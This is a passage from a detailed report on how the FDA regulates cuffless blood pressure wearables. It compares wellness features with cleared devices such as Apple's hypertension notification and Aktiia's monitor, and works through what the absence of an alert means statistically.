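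Apple's hypertension notification would need clearance under either version of the policy. The software analyzes optical sensor data from an Apple Watch over 30-day periods and tells users they may have hypertension if it finds patterns that suggest it. In the clearance letter, K250507, the FDA (2025) limits the feature to adults aged 22 or older without a previous diagnosis and excludes use during pregnancy. The FDA also doesn't allow Apple to offer it for checking whether treatment works or for "blood pressure surveillance".

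Samsung says its feature, which displays a blood pressure on request, did not need clearance. Apple's feature never displays one but needed clearance because it names a disease and suggests that the user may have it. A company therefore cannot avoid device status by hiding the number if it keeps the medical conclusion. The FDA put Apple's software under a different regulation from blood pressure monitors. The earlier product that Apple cited for comparison, Viz HCM, analyzes hospital electrocardiograms for signs of a thickened heart muscle.

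Happy Health has reportedly gone further than Aktiia by removing the cuff altogether. *FDA Clears First Continuous Cuffless Blood Pressure Ring* (Yesil, 2026) reported in October that the FDA had cleared the company's ring to measure blood pressure passively from the finger, without calibration, after a trial of 85 patients with a pressure line in an artery. Yesil gives no 510(k) number, so anyone relying on the clearance should find it in the FDA's database and check which users and conditions it covers.

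Happy Health's business explains why it would seek clearance. The company obtained clearance for its home sleep test in June 2025. Customers of its sleep service order a test online, wear the ring overnight and then consult a sleep physician, according to Sleep Review. A company that sells diagnosis can't describe its measurements as wellness, and a blood pressure reading would be of little use to its physicians if they couldn't act on it.

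| Product | Route | What the user sees | Cuff readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oura Blood Pressure Signals | Wellness | Overnight patterns, no pressure figures | Users can log them |
| Samsung Galaxy Watch | Wellness | Systolic, diastolic and pulse | Every 28 days |
| Signal Ring | No clearance | Systolic and diastolic | None, according to its maker |
| Aktiia G0 | Cleared | Blood pressure and pulse | Every 24 hours |
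| Apple hypertension notification | Cleared | A notice of possible hypertension | None |
| Happy Health ring | Reported cleared | Continuous blood pressure | None |

### Time and cost

The FDA took 139 days to decide on Aktiia's submission, compared with an average of 125 for cardiovascular devices, according to *FDA 510(k) Submission Details*. Apple waited 202 days, from February 21 to September 11, 2025. These are calendar days, so they can include time a company spent answering the FDA's questions.

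The wait usually starts before the company runs its clinical study. RAPS notes that the FDA strongly recommends early consultation for cuffless devices. This takes about 75 days. If its experience fell between Aktiia's and Apple's, Alder would spend roughly seven to nine months waiting for the FDA, not counting the study. A product with new technology that raises different safety questions may instead need a De Novo request or premarket approval, both of which are more demanding.

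A product doesn't necessarily go on sale as soon as the FDA clears it. *FDA clears over-the-counter cuffless blood pressure monitor* (Becker's Hospital Review, July 2025) reported that Aktiia planned to start US sales in 2026, at least about six months after clearance.

The FDA's standard fee for a 510(k) is in the tens of thousands of dollars, with a discount for small businesses. For most startups, the clinical study and the staff who run a quality system will cost far more. As an example of what a large company can afford, Apple trained one part of its model on sensor data from more than 86,000 people and another on data from more than 9,800 people who also measured their blood pressure at home. A wellness company building a similar feature would also have to pay for most of that work, because it was needed to make the feature work at all.

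The wellness route saves a company less if it would test its product thoroughly anyway. If Alder runs the 170-person study in the FDA's draft, it will already have paid for much of the evidence a submission needs. Clearance would then add the fee, the wait and the continuing duties. If Alder tests 20 employees instead, the wellness route looks much cheaper, but most of the extra saving comes from collecting weaker evidence.

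### What clearance allows a company to claim

Clearance lets a company make only the specific medical claims that the FDA has cleared. Apple may tell users that they might have hypertension, but it may not promote the same software for checking whether blood pressure medication is working. Aktiia may call its product a blood pressure monitor, but its clearance doesn't cover 65-year-olds. The wellness policy has no such age limit, so Samsung can offer its readings to the older adults Aktiia's clearance excludes, even though hypertension is more common among them and a wrong reading could matter more.

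| | Wellness product | Cleared device |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the FDA | None | 139 days for Aktiia, 202 for Apple, plus any earlier consultation |
| Main costs | Validation at a level the maker chooses, and review of all claims and screens | Clinical study, fee and quality system |
| Permitted claims | Sleep, recovery, fitness and similar uses | The medical uses named in the clearance |
| Use by doctors | Patients may share readings, but the maker may not promote medical use | The maker may promote medical use within the clearance |
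| Changes to the product | The maker decides whether it still qualifies | A new 510(k) if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness |
| Duties to the FDA | The FDA does not intend to enforce them | Registration, labeling, quality system and reports of harm |

The row on changes matters for software that a company updates every few weeks. Apple obtained clearance for a "predetermined change control plan" along with its feature. Such a plan describes future changes, which the company can then make without a new 510(k) as long as it follows the plan. Aktiia's submission did not include one. Alder would want one if it expected to retrain its model after launch.

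### Doctors and insurers

Clearance may not persuade doctors to use a product. In *Why your patients should think twice on cuffless BP devices*, an article for the American Medical Association, Smith urges caution despite noting that the FDA had recently cleared several such devices. A doctor can reasonably ask whether the clearance covers a particular patient. The clearance for Aktiia's monitor, for example, would not cover a 70-year-old.

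The two routes differ legally in what a company may invite doctors to do. Innolitics' summary of Aktiia's system describes health professionals reviewing readings in the app to follow blood pressure trends. Alder could not advertise that use on the wellness route.

EMARKETER's *Wearables maker Oura pushes deeper into health tech* reports that insurers and health systems have shown limited interest in using wearable data to assess risk or manage care, but it expects the new health features to open up partnerships. Payment rules favor medical devices. Medicare, for example, pays doctors for remote monitoring of blood pressure and other readings only if the patient uses a medical device as the law defines it. That payment would be hard to justify for a band whose maker tells every customer it is not a medical device.

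Customers can still buy some wellness products with money from tax-free health savings and flexible spending accounts. Oura says its ring and membership qualify. US tax law defines the medical care these accounts pay for in words close to the legal definition of a device, and both definitions include the treatment and prevention of disease. Tax treatment doesn't decide whether a product is a device, but a maker that advertises both "eligible medical expense" and "not for medical use" gives the FDA an obvious reason to question those claims.

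### Oura's proposal for a third category

Tom Hale, Oura's chief executive, criticized the choice between the two routes in *The Wall Street Journal* in December 2025. According to Oura, he wrote that companies must either remove useful functions to stay in the wellness category or accept slower development. He proposed a third category, "digital health screeners", for products that look for signs of problems such as high blood pressure or sleep apnea. These screeners would have to meet standards for accuracy and reliability but would not go through the full process for a diagnostic device.

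Oura's plans illustrate the problem Hale describes. Besides its wellness feature, the company is studying a tool for finding hidden hypertension risk, and it expects the FDA to regulate that tool. Both may use the same ring and much of the same data. People who don't know they have hypertension are the most likely to benefit, but Oura isn't allowed to use the wellness feature to tell them they have it.

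Oura calls the January guidance a step toward Hale's vision. It is one for blood pressure estimates, but not for screening, which is still a medical purpose. The written policy moved the boundary between wellness products and products that need FDA clearance, but it did not create a third category.

The best argument against the proposal is that screeners can already reach consumers. Apple's notification identifies possible hypertension for follow-up without making a diagnosis, which is very close to what Hale wants. The FDA cleared it for over-the-counter sale in under seven months, and has also authorized Samsung's sleep apnea feature. If reviews take too long, the FDA could exempt a well-understood type of class II device from 510(k) review while keeping its other requirements. That might achieve most of Hale's aim without a new legal category.

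A second objection is the risk of wrong results. Suppose 100,000 people without a diagnosis use a screener and 20,000 of them have hypertension. If it detects half of them, 10,000 people get a useful warning, and the other 10,000 may be falsely reassured. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the users without hypertension, 4,000 people get a false alarm. At 15%, there would be 12,000 false alarms, more than the number of cases found. Whether screeners deserve lighter rules therefore depends on which standards they must meet and who checks the results. In its account of the proposal, Oura calls for "appropriate" standards but gives no figures and doesn't say who would check that screeners meet them. Oura does say that outside researchers have validated some of its measurements, such as heart rate and sleep stages, but that is little evidence of how well a hypertension screener would work.

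Hale is right that the gap between the two routes is wide. But a lighter route would mainly benefit companies, including Oura, if its standards were weak, and it would be much like the clearance Apple obtained if they were strong.

### Device duties that fall away

For a qualifying wellness product, the FDA does not intend to enforce four continuing duties that Aktiia and Apple must meet. A company can still adopt parts of them voluntarily, and Alder would have reasons to do so:

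| Duty | What a cleared device's maker must do | What Alder could keep |
|---|---|---|
| Registration and listing | Register the business with the FDA every year and list its devices | Nothing needed |
| Quality system | Control and document design changes, deal with faulty products, and investigate and correct the causes of problems | A record of each software version, its tests and who approved it |
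| Device labeling | Follow the FDA's labeling rules and put a unique identifier on the label and package | Clear instructions on initialization and known limits |
| Adverse-event reporting | Report deaths and serious injuries the device may have contributed to, and certain malfunctions | A log of complaints, with a doctor to review serious ones |

Registration would do little for Alder's customers. The quality system matters more because the product is mostly software. An update could, for example, make Morning Pressure read 10 mmHg too low for people with darker skin. The device rules would require Alder to test and document the change before release, investigate complaints and fix the cause. Under the wellness policy, Alder could release the update overnight, and the FDA might never learn of the error.

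Adverse-event reports also protect people who use other companies' products. If several makers reported that users with very high blood pressure had gotten normal readings, the FDA could spot a weakness in the technology that no company would see in its own complaints. Without reports from makers of wellness products, the FDA would have to rely on lawsuits, news stories and voluntary complaints.

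### Laws that still apply

Bloomberg Government's *FDA Eases Wellness Device Regulation, But Marketing Is Still Key* (2026) warns that products outside the FDA's device rules become subject to other laws, including those on deceptive marketing, product liability and privacy. Many of these laws also cover cleared devices sold to consumers, so clearance wouldn't exempt Alder from them. If Alder sells a wellness product instead, they would be most of the law that still applies to it.

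The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive advertising, and it expects a company to have evidence for a health claim before making it. The evidence has to support the specific claim, which partly makes up for the FDA not defining "validated". If Alder advertises that its band "shows when your blood pressure changes", it would need something like the FDA's change test. Accurate readings taken just after initialization would not be enough. A disclaimer that the band is for wellness would not help, since the claim about changes would still be misleading.

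The FTC also has a rule on health data breaches, which covers many apps and wearables that fall outside HIPAA, the federal law on medical privacy. A company must tell affected users within 60 days of discovering a breach, and must notify the FTC at the same time if the breach affects 500 or more people. If Alder passed readings to an advertising company without users' permission, that could also count as a breach.

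State privacy laws differ in which wearable data they cover. Bloomberg Government names Illinois, Texas and Washington as states with separate laws on biometric data. The Illinois law lists identifiers such as fingerprints, voiceprints and face scans, so it probably doesn't cover a blood pressure estimate. Washington also has a broader law on consumer health data, which covers vital signs and lets consumers sue. Alder should check what each law covers instead of assuming that "biometric" includes everything a body sensor records.

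Companies can face private lawsuits on either route. Consumers can't sue to enforce the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, so they generally rely on state law about false advertising, unfair business practices or defective products. Premarket approval blocks many such suits over a device's safety, but 510(k) clearance usually does not. Someone who trusted a wrong reading could sue either Aktiia or Samsung, although Aktiia could show the court test results that the FDA had reviewed.

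WHOOP was sued in the federal court for Northern California on November 18, 2025, in *Rowe v. Whoop, Inc.* Karow cites the complaint when discussing the legal risk WHOOP took by continuing to market its blood pressure feature after the FDA's warning.

The FDA closed its case on WHOOP in June 2026, but that does not settle a private lawsuit. The closeout letter covers the feature "as modified", while a complaint from November 2025 can only concern what WHOOP had sold by then. A plaintiff could use the FDA's warning as evidence that customers paid for an unauthorized device. WHOOP could answer that the agency later accepted this kind of feature, and that the lack of authorization alone cost customers nothing. The wellness guidance binds neither the court nor the plaintiff, so a court would weigh those arguments under its own rules. Alder should keep dated copies of its advertisements, screens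 and test reports, because a lawsuit may concern a version it stopped selling years earlier.

### When to reconsider the choice

A company doesn't have to choose one route for everything. Oura and Samsung both offer wellness features while developing or selling regulated ones, and Alder could launch Morning Pressure now and seek clearance for a hypertension notification later. The risk is that a small change moves the wellness feature into medical territory without anyone at Alder making a decision. These events should trigger a fresh review:

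| Event at Alder | Likely consequence |
|---|---|
| Marketing wants to write "Find out if your blood pressure is too high" | Needs clearance: the claim offers screening |
| The app will tell users they may have hypertension | Needs clearance, like Apple's notification |
| A clinic wants readings sent to its staff so they can adjust medication | Needs clearance: the purpose is medical management |
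| An insurer wants bands for members with hypertension | Probably needs clearance: the way Alder distributes the band indicates a medical use |
| The next band uses microneedles | Needs FDA review, whatever the claims |
| The cuff interval grows from 28 days to 90 | Can stay wellness, but needs new stability tests |
| Users report serious harm after trusting low readings | Stop and investigate: the band may not be low-risk |
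| The FDA revises or withdraws the guidance | Check every feature again |

A general link to a doctor is harder to classify than the clinic's request. Oura connects members to Counsel's physicians and to a sleep care service from ResMed, which makes sleep apnea equipment. A link that is always in the app is fairly easy to defend as a separate service. If it appears only after a high reading and sends that reading to the doctor, it becomes part of a system for finding and managing disease. Alder would be safer keeping the link in a fixed place and letting users decide what to share.

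What executives say about how customers use a product can also affect how its intended use is judged. EMARKETER cites Oura's chief medical officer as saying that half of the ring's users use its data to help manage a chronic condition. The statement is about the ring in general, and managing a condition could simply mean sleeping more. But if Alder's own survey found that half its customers used Morning Pressure to manage hypertension, that knowledge could count as evidence of intended use. Alder should check whether its advertisements or design had encouraged that use, correct them if so, and consider seeking clearance if people were buying the band mainly for that purpose.

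Timing matters most for the clinic contract. If Alder signs it in January and starts its submission the same month, it could spend most of the year on testing and FDA review before it is allowed to supply the readings. Alder should make the contract's start date depend on clearance and leave the wellness version unchanged until then.

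## What a user or doctor can conclude from a wellness reading

A reading of 124/79 looks the same on Alder's band as on a cleared monitor, so a wearer can't tell from the screen which regulatory route the company took. Anyone who wants to rely on the reading has to look elsewhere for evidence that supports it.

### Look up whether the FDA has cleared the feature

The FDA lists its clearances in a public 510(k) database. Searching by company works best, because a feature's official name can differ from the one in the app store. The entry for Apple's notification gives the number K250507, the dates of submission and decision, and the result "Substantially Equivalent", which means the FDA cleared it. The entry links to a summary of the permitted users and uses and the test results. Devices that took the De Novo route, such as Biolinq Shine, are listed in a separate database, with numbers starting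 with DEN.

The clearance entry has to be for the specific feature, because a watch with a cleared heart rhythm function can also display a blood pressure estimate that the FDA has not reviewed. "FDA registered" is not enough, since it means only that a company has added itself to the agency's list. The clearance also has to cover the wearer. Apple's clearance for its hypertension feature, for example, excludes anyone already diagnosed with hypertension.

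A feature with no entry may still be accurate, but no FDA reviewer has examined the evidence for it, so the maker's own tests matter more.

### Find out whom the maker tested

A test report is most useful when it covers the same product, the same type of reading and people like the wearer. A 70-year-old, for example, learns little from a test on volunteers in their thirties. If the maker has published no test results, a customer can only ask for them.

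Trying the product at home for a few days is a poor test of its accuracy, because an inaccurate product can still give steady, plausible readings. In *A Smartwatch or Just a Watch?*, researchers tested a consumer watch called the KC08 on 100 adults. Its average systolic reading was 112 mmHg, close to the reference device's 109, and repeated readings from the same person varied by less than 2%. But the agreement between the two devices for individuals was only 0.05, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The standard deviation of systolic pressure across the group was 15 mmHg on the reference device but only 6 on the watch. The watch gave nearly everyone a number close to 112, which could be 28 mmHg too low or 35 too high for a given person.

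### Check the type of reading and the last cuff setup

A trend shows wearers only how they compare with their own past. Someone whose arrow stays level could have a steady systolic pressure of 118 or 158. A value indicates the actual level only if the maker's tests support it. Scores are even further from a measurement. In its report on wearables in medical practice, the American Medical Association (AMA, 2026) advises doctors to treat companies' proprietary composite scores as "low-confidence adjuncts" until accuracy data are available, and to give cleared outputs priority over wellness scores when making or recording a clinical decision.

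If the product has to be initialized with a cuff, the date of the last cuff reading also matters. Samsung asks for a new cuff reading every 28 days, so a watch reading on day 40 is outside the period the company supports. Starting or changing blood pressure medication is a good reason to repeat the setup early, because the stored starting point may no longer apply.

The cuff readings taken during setup are worth recording. A cuff reading of 146/92, for example, is better evidence of the wearer's blood pressure than a month of estimates calibrated to it.

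### Confirm the reading with a cuff

Apple's alert encourages users to measure their blood pressure at home for seven days and then talk to a doctor, according to *Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension* (Lin, 2026), published by the American Academy of Family Physicians. Someone using a wellness product can take the same week of readings. They need a validated upper-arm cuff of the right size, and should sit and rest as Samsung describes for its own setup. Participants in Apple's clinical study took two readings each morning and two each night, according to Japan's device regulator, the PMDA. Over a week, that schedule gives 28 readings to average.

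In its validation paper, Apple (2025) lists the categories for home averages, which it takes from US cardiology guidelines:

| Home average (mmHg) | Category |
|---|---|
| Below 120 and below 80 | Normal |
| 120–129 and below 80 | Elevated |
| 130–134 or 80–84 | Stage 1 hypertension |
| 135 or more, or 85 or more | Stage 2 hypertension |

Suppose Alder's band has shown about 124/79 all week and the cuff averages 138/86. The wearer should trust the cuff and take its readings to a doctor. If the two agree, the band was accurate that week, but it might still miss a later rise. A very high cuff reading, or a symptom such as chest pain, is a reason to get help at once without waiting for the week to end.

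The doctor's next step is largely the same whichever wearable produced the reading. Adam Bress, a University of Utah researcher who studied Apple's alerts, recommends a careful cuff measurement in the office, followed if needed by home or ambulatory monitoring. The same steps apply when the office reading is high and the band's readings are low, the situation the FDA described to WHOOP in 2025. A home cuff or ambulatory monitor, unlike a band the FDA hasn't reviewed, can show whether the patient has white coat hypertension.

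Normal readings need checking as well. Jessilyn Dunn of Duke told Martinez that users of cleared devices often confirm abnormal readings but may accept normal ones without another test, though she calls the evidence for this anecdotal. Wearing a band doesn't lengthen the recommended interval between blood pressure screenings. Current guidelines recommend screening every three to five years for adults under 40 without extra risk factors, and every year from 40, according to the University of Utah's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch's Ability* (2026).

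### What the absence of an alert means

Apple's hypertension notification is a good case for judging how much the absence of an alert should reassure a user, because its detection rates are public. Apple enrolled 2,229 adults without a hypertension diagnosis, who wore the watch for 30 days and measured their blood pressure with a home cuff. The main analysis covered the 1,863 with enough usable data. Of the 585 who had hypertension, 241 got an alert, a sensitivity of 41.2%. Of the 1,278 without it, 1,179 got no alert, a specificity of 92.3%.

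Now take 1,000 adults, 30% of whom have hypertension without knowing it:

| | Hypertension | No hypertension | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 124 | 54 | 178 |
| No alert | 176 | 646 | 822 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Among 1,000 people, 300 of whom have hypertension, the watch detects 124 cases, misses 176 and raises 54 false alarms. An alert therefore raises a user's chance of having hypertension from 30% to about 70%, while the absence of an alert lowers it only to 21%.

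A hypertension rate of 30% is realistic. In a February 2026 research letter in *JAMA*, Jordana Cohen, Bress and colleagues applied Apple's figures to a national health survey. Their sample of 3,983 people represented 127 million US adults, according to HCPLive's *Apple Watch Hypertension Notifications May Give False Reassurance*. They calculated that 69% of people with an alert would have hypertension and that 79% of people without one would not. Not getting an alert is less reassuring than the 79% suggests, because about 70% of the whole group had no hypertension to begin with.

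The result depends heavily on who is wearing the watch:

| Group | Chance of hypertension beforehand | After an alert | After no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 14% | 47% | 10% |
| Hispanic adults | 24% | 63% | 17% |
| Non-Hispanic Black adults | 36% | 75% | 26% |
| 60 and over | 45% | 81% | 34% |

These figures match a calculation that uses the same sensitivity and specificity for every group. In Apple's study, however, the feature detected a smaller share of cases and gave fewer false alarms in people under 60 than in older people. Getting no alert is therefore probably a little less reassuring for a 25-year-old, and a little more reassuring for a 65-year-old, than the table suggests.

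The watch's detection rate also rose with severity, from only 30% for people with stage 1 hypertension to 54% for those with stage 2. Of the 99 people who got an alert without having hypertension, 53 had elevated blood pressure, the category just below hypertension.

The table covers one 30-day period, but people wear a watch for years. The FDA reports that specificity fell to 86.4% in a two-year study with six such periods. At that rate, the 54 false alarms among 700 people would become about 95. The summary does not report sensitivity for the two-year study, so the number of extra cases found over time is unknown.

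The watch may also send no notification because it had too little data. The algorithm uses readings taken about every two hours while the wearer is awake and sitting still. In the PMDA's version of the analysis, 83 of 1,942 participants had insufficient data, even though Apple had told everyone to wear the watch for at least 12 hours a day, an instruction ordinary users don't get.

Apple chose a setting for its hypertension feature that kept false alarms low but missed more cases. The PMDA reports that the study's targets were a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 90%. The feature could therefore miss most cases and still meet its targets, which is why the FDA states in its clearance that the absence of a notification "does not indicate the absence of hypertension."

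### Why the same sum fails for a wellness product

The calculation depends on how often the product warns people who have hypertension and how often it gives no warning to people who don't. The wellness policy does not require either figure, and a maker that is not allowed to offer screening has little reason to measure them.

Publishing the mean error would not show whether a watch can detect hypertension. The KC08 watch's mean error for systolic pressure was only about 3.5 mmHg, but its readings clustered so tightly around 112 mmHg that, if they followed a bell curve, only about one in 700 would reach 130. Anyone using it to look for hypertension would miss almost every case.

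Alder's notices could reach almost any share of people with hypertension. Of the 300 people with hypertension, 90 would get no warning if the notices reached 70% of them, and 270 would get none if the notices reached 10%. A wearer who sees no notice can't tell which rate applies.

Alder's personal trigger makes the absence of a notice even less useful, because a person steady at 152 gets a notice about as rarely as a person steady at 118. When people with and without hypertension are equally likely to get no notice, a user who had a 30% chance of hypertension still has a 30% chance after getting none.

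### How people use the readings

Many wearers take their data to doctors. *What's your score?* reports a December 2025 survey of 8,000 US adults by Rock Health, a digital health investor. Among wearable owners, 59% had discussed their data with a healthcare provider, half of them regularly, and another 20% wanted to. An academic survey, *User Experiences and Attitudes Toward Sharing Wearable Activity Tracker Data*, found that 47% of 446 current and former tracker users had discussed their data with a provider and 43% had shared it directly.

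There is less evidence on people with serious or chronic illness. *Wearable Device Adoption, Physical Activity, and Health Data Sharing* uses a 2024 national survey that included 1,062 US cancer survivors, of whom 330 used wearables. About 43% of those users described their health as very good or excellent, compared with 28% of the other survivors. Rock Health also found that device owners were healthier than non-owners. People in poorer health, who could gain most from an early warning, are therefore less likely to be wearing a device that could give one.

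From the doctor's side, such conversations are common but not yet routine. The AMA and the medical news company Medscape surveyed 2,222 physicians in the United States, Canada and four European countries between January and early March 2026. Over the previous three months:

- 21% had patients ask them at least weekly to review or discuss wearable data.
- 16% had patients book a visit at least weekly because of concerns about such data.
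- Among the 720 US physicians, 28% had taken some clinical action at least weekly after reviewing it.

Only 6% of the US physicians surveyed had built wearable data into their normal workflow. But more than a quarter acted on wearable data every week, even though the wellness policy assumes that wellness readings are not for medical use. The survey covered both FDA-cleared and wellness functions, so it doesn't show how many of those actions followed a reading from a function the FDA had not reviewed.

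Studies of heart rhythm alerts give some idea of the work false alarms can create. *Rates and predictors of hospital visits after "Possible AF" alerts* covers 3,820 older adults in Japan with hypertension who used a home electrocardiogram monitor for three months. Of these, 1,700 got at least one alert for possible atrial fibrillation, and physicians who reviewed the recordings confirmed it in 220. USC's *An Apple (Watch) a Day* cites a 2020 case study in which rhythm notifications led to repeated, unnecessary emergency and clinic visits, though a single case can't establish how often this happens.

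### The dispute over informational harm

Informational harm is harm from what a reading leads someone to do or not do, such as skipping a checkup or worrying without cause. John Whyte, chief executive of the AMA, argues that the FDA's approach leaves too much room for it. In his 2026 *JAMA* Viewpoint, *The Need to Avoid a Regulatory Gray Zone in Digital Wellness*, he argues that consumers don't separate wellness from medicine as regulators do. A person worried about heart disease may buy a band sold for "heart health", and a constant stream of figures can look clinically precise even with a disclaimer.

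Whyte's main evidence is a comparison with dietary supplements. Since 1994, US law has let supplement makers claim that their products do things like improve memory without the proof that a drug needs. The labels carry disclaimers, but Henry writes in *It's time to rethink how wellness apps, devices are regulated* that studies suggest consumers may still assume the products have been validated more than they have. The comparison supports the claim that disclaimers work poorly, but it doesn't show how often wrong wearable readings hurt people.

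Gregory Curfman, *JAMA*'s executive editor, is more reserved in a second paper in the journal. Curfman thinks more complex products, such as those using AI, may need additional rules, and expects regulators to focus on the boundary between wellness and diagnosis, but stresses that current law excludes low-risk wellness software from the definition of a device. *Experts question need for more regulatory scrutiny of digital wellness devices* (Craven, 2026) reports that Curfman would reserve strict rules for cases where protecting the public clearly requires them.

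Makers answer that people benefit from learning about a problem early. Apple points out that about half of adults with hypertension worldwide don't know they have it, and that single office measurements often miss it. Its study shows that the watch can find some of these people, but not that they then saw a doctor or lowered their blood pressure. Bress, who warns about false reassurance, agrees that it is "a good thing" if alerts bring people into care and cuff measurements confirm the result. These points apply to a cleared product that is allowed to name hypertension. A wellness band is allowed only to suggest that an evaluation could help, and its maker may have no detection rate to cite.

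*Why the FDA's new digital health guidance has physicians on edge* (Pratt, 2026) quotes Jorge Nieva, an oncologist at the University of Southern California, who considers wellness products "largely harmless" and notes that injured customers can still sue. Thomas Kingsley of UCLA Health thinks that the industry's record of exaggerated claims would justify more oversight in principle, but that reviewing every product is unrealistic. He also told MDLinx that the guidance mostly formalizes how companies and regulators already treated these products. That is true of heart rate and of oxygen readings for sport, but not of blood pressure.

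Nieva's confidence is hard to test. David Cutler, the California physician who criticized the lack of public comment, told Pratt that the frequency and severity of harm will be hard to measure if nobody at the FDA monitors it. Lawsuits are a weak substitute for that monitoring, because someone who has a stroke after years of reassuring readings may never connect the stroke to the readings.

Caspian Kuma Folmsbee, a primary care provider in Chicago, objects to the alerts even when they are right. In *How Good is the Apple Watch at Detecting Hypertension?*, Folmsbee calculates that if 20% of a hypothetical 10 million users had undiagnosed hypertension, about 820,000 users would get a correct alert and 640,000 a false one. All of them would compete with patients who are already ill for appointments. A week of home cuff readings would remove many of the false alarms before anyone called a clinic.

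Whether a feature does more good than harm depends on how people behave after seeing the result. In the example of 1,000 adults, if half of the 124 who get a correct alert have a cuff check they would otherwise have skipped, the feature helps 62 people. That benefit is canceled out if 62 of the 176 people whose condition it missed, or about 35%, skip a check they would otherwise have had. Neither Apple nor its critics give a figure for either share. Researchers could find out by following people who receive normal readings and people who receive alerts, and recording who gets a cuff measurement over the next year.

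For a wellness band, even the 124 and the 176 are unknown. Whyte proposes stricter evidence standards for products that give individual physiological readings, including independent validation, and more monitoring of widely used products. Some of this might require Congress to give the FDA more authority. Whyte also proposes a more modest step, a label telling buyers whether a product rests on customer experience, observational data, performance tests or clinical trials. Kingsley's objection about the FDA's limited capacity applies much less to a label than to a review of every product, and buyers could read the label before paying for the band.
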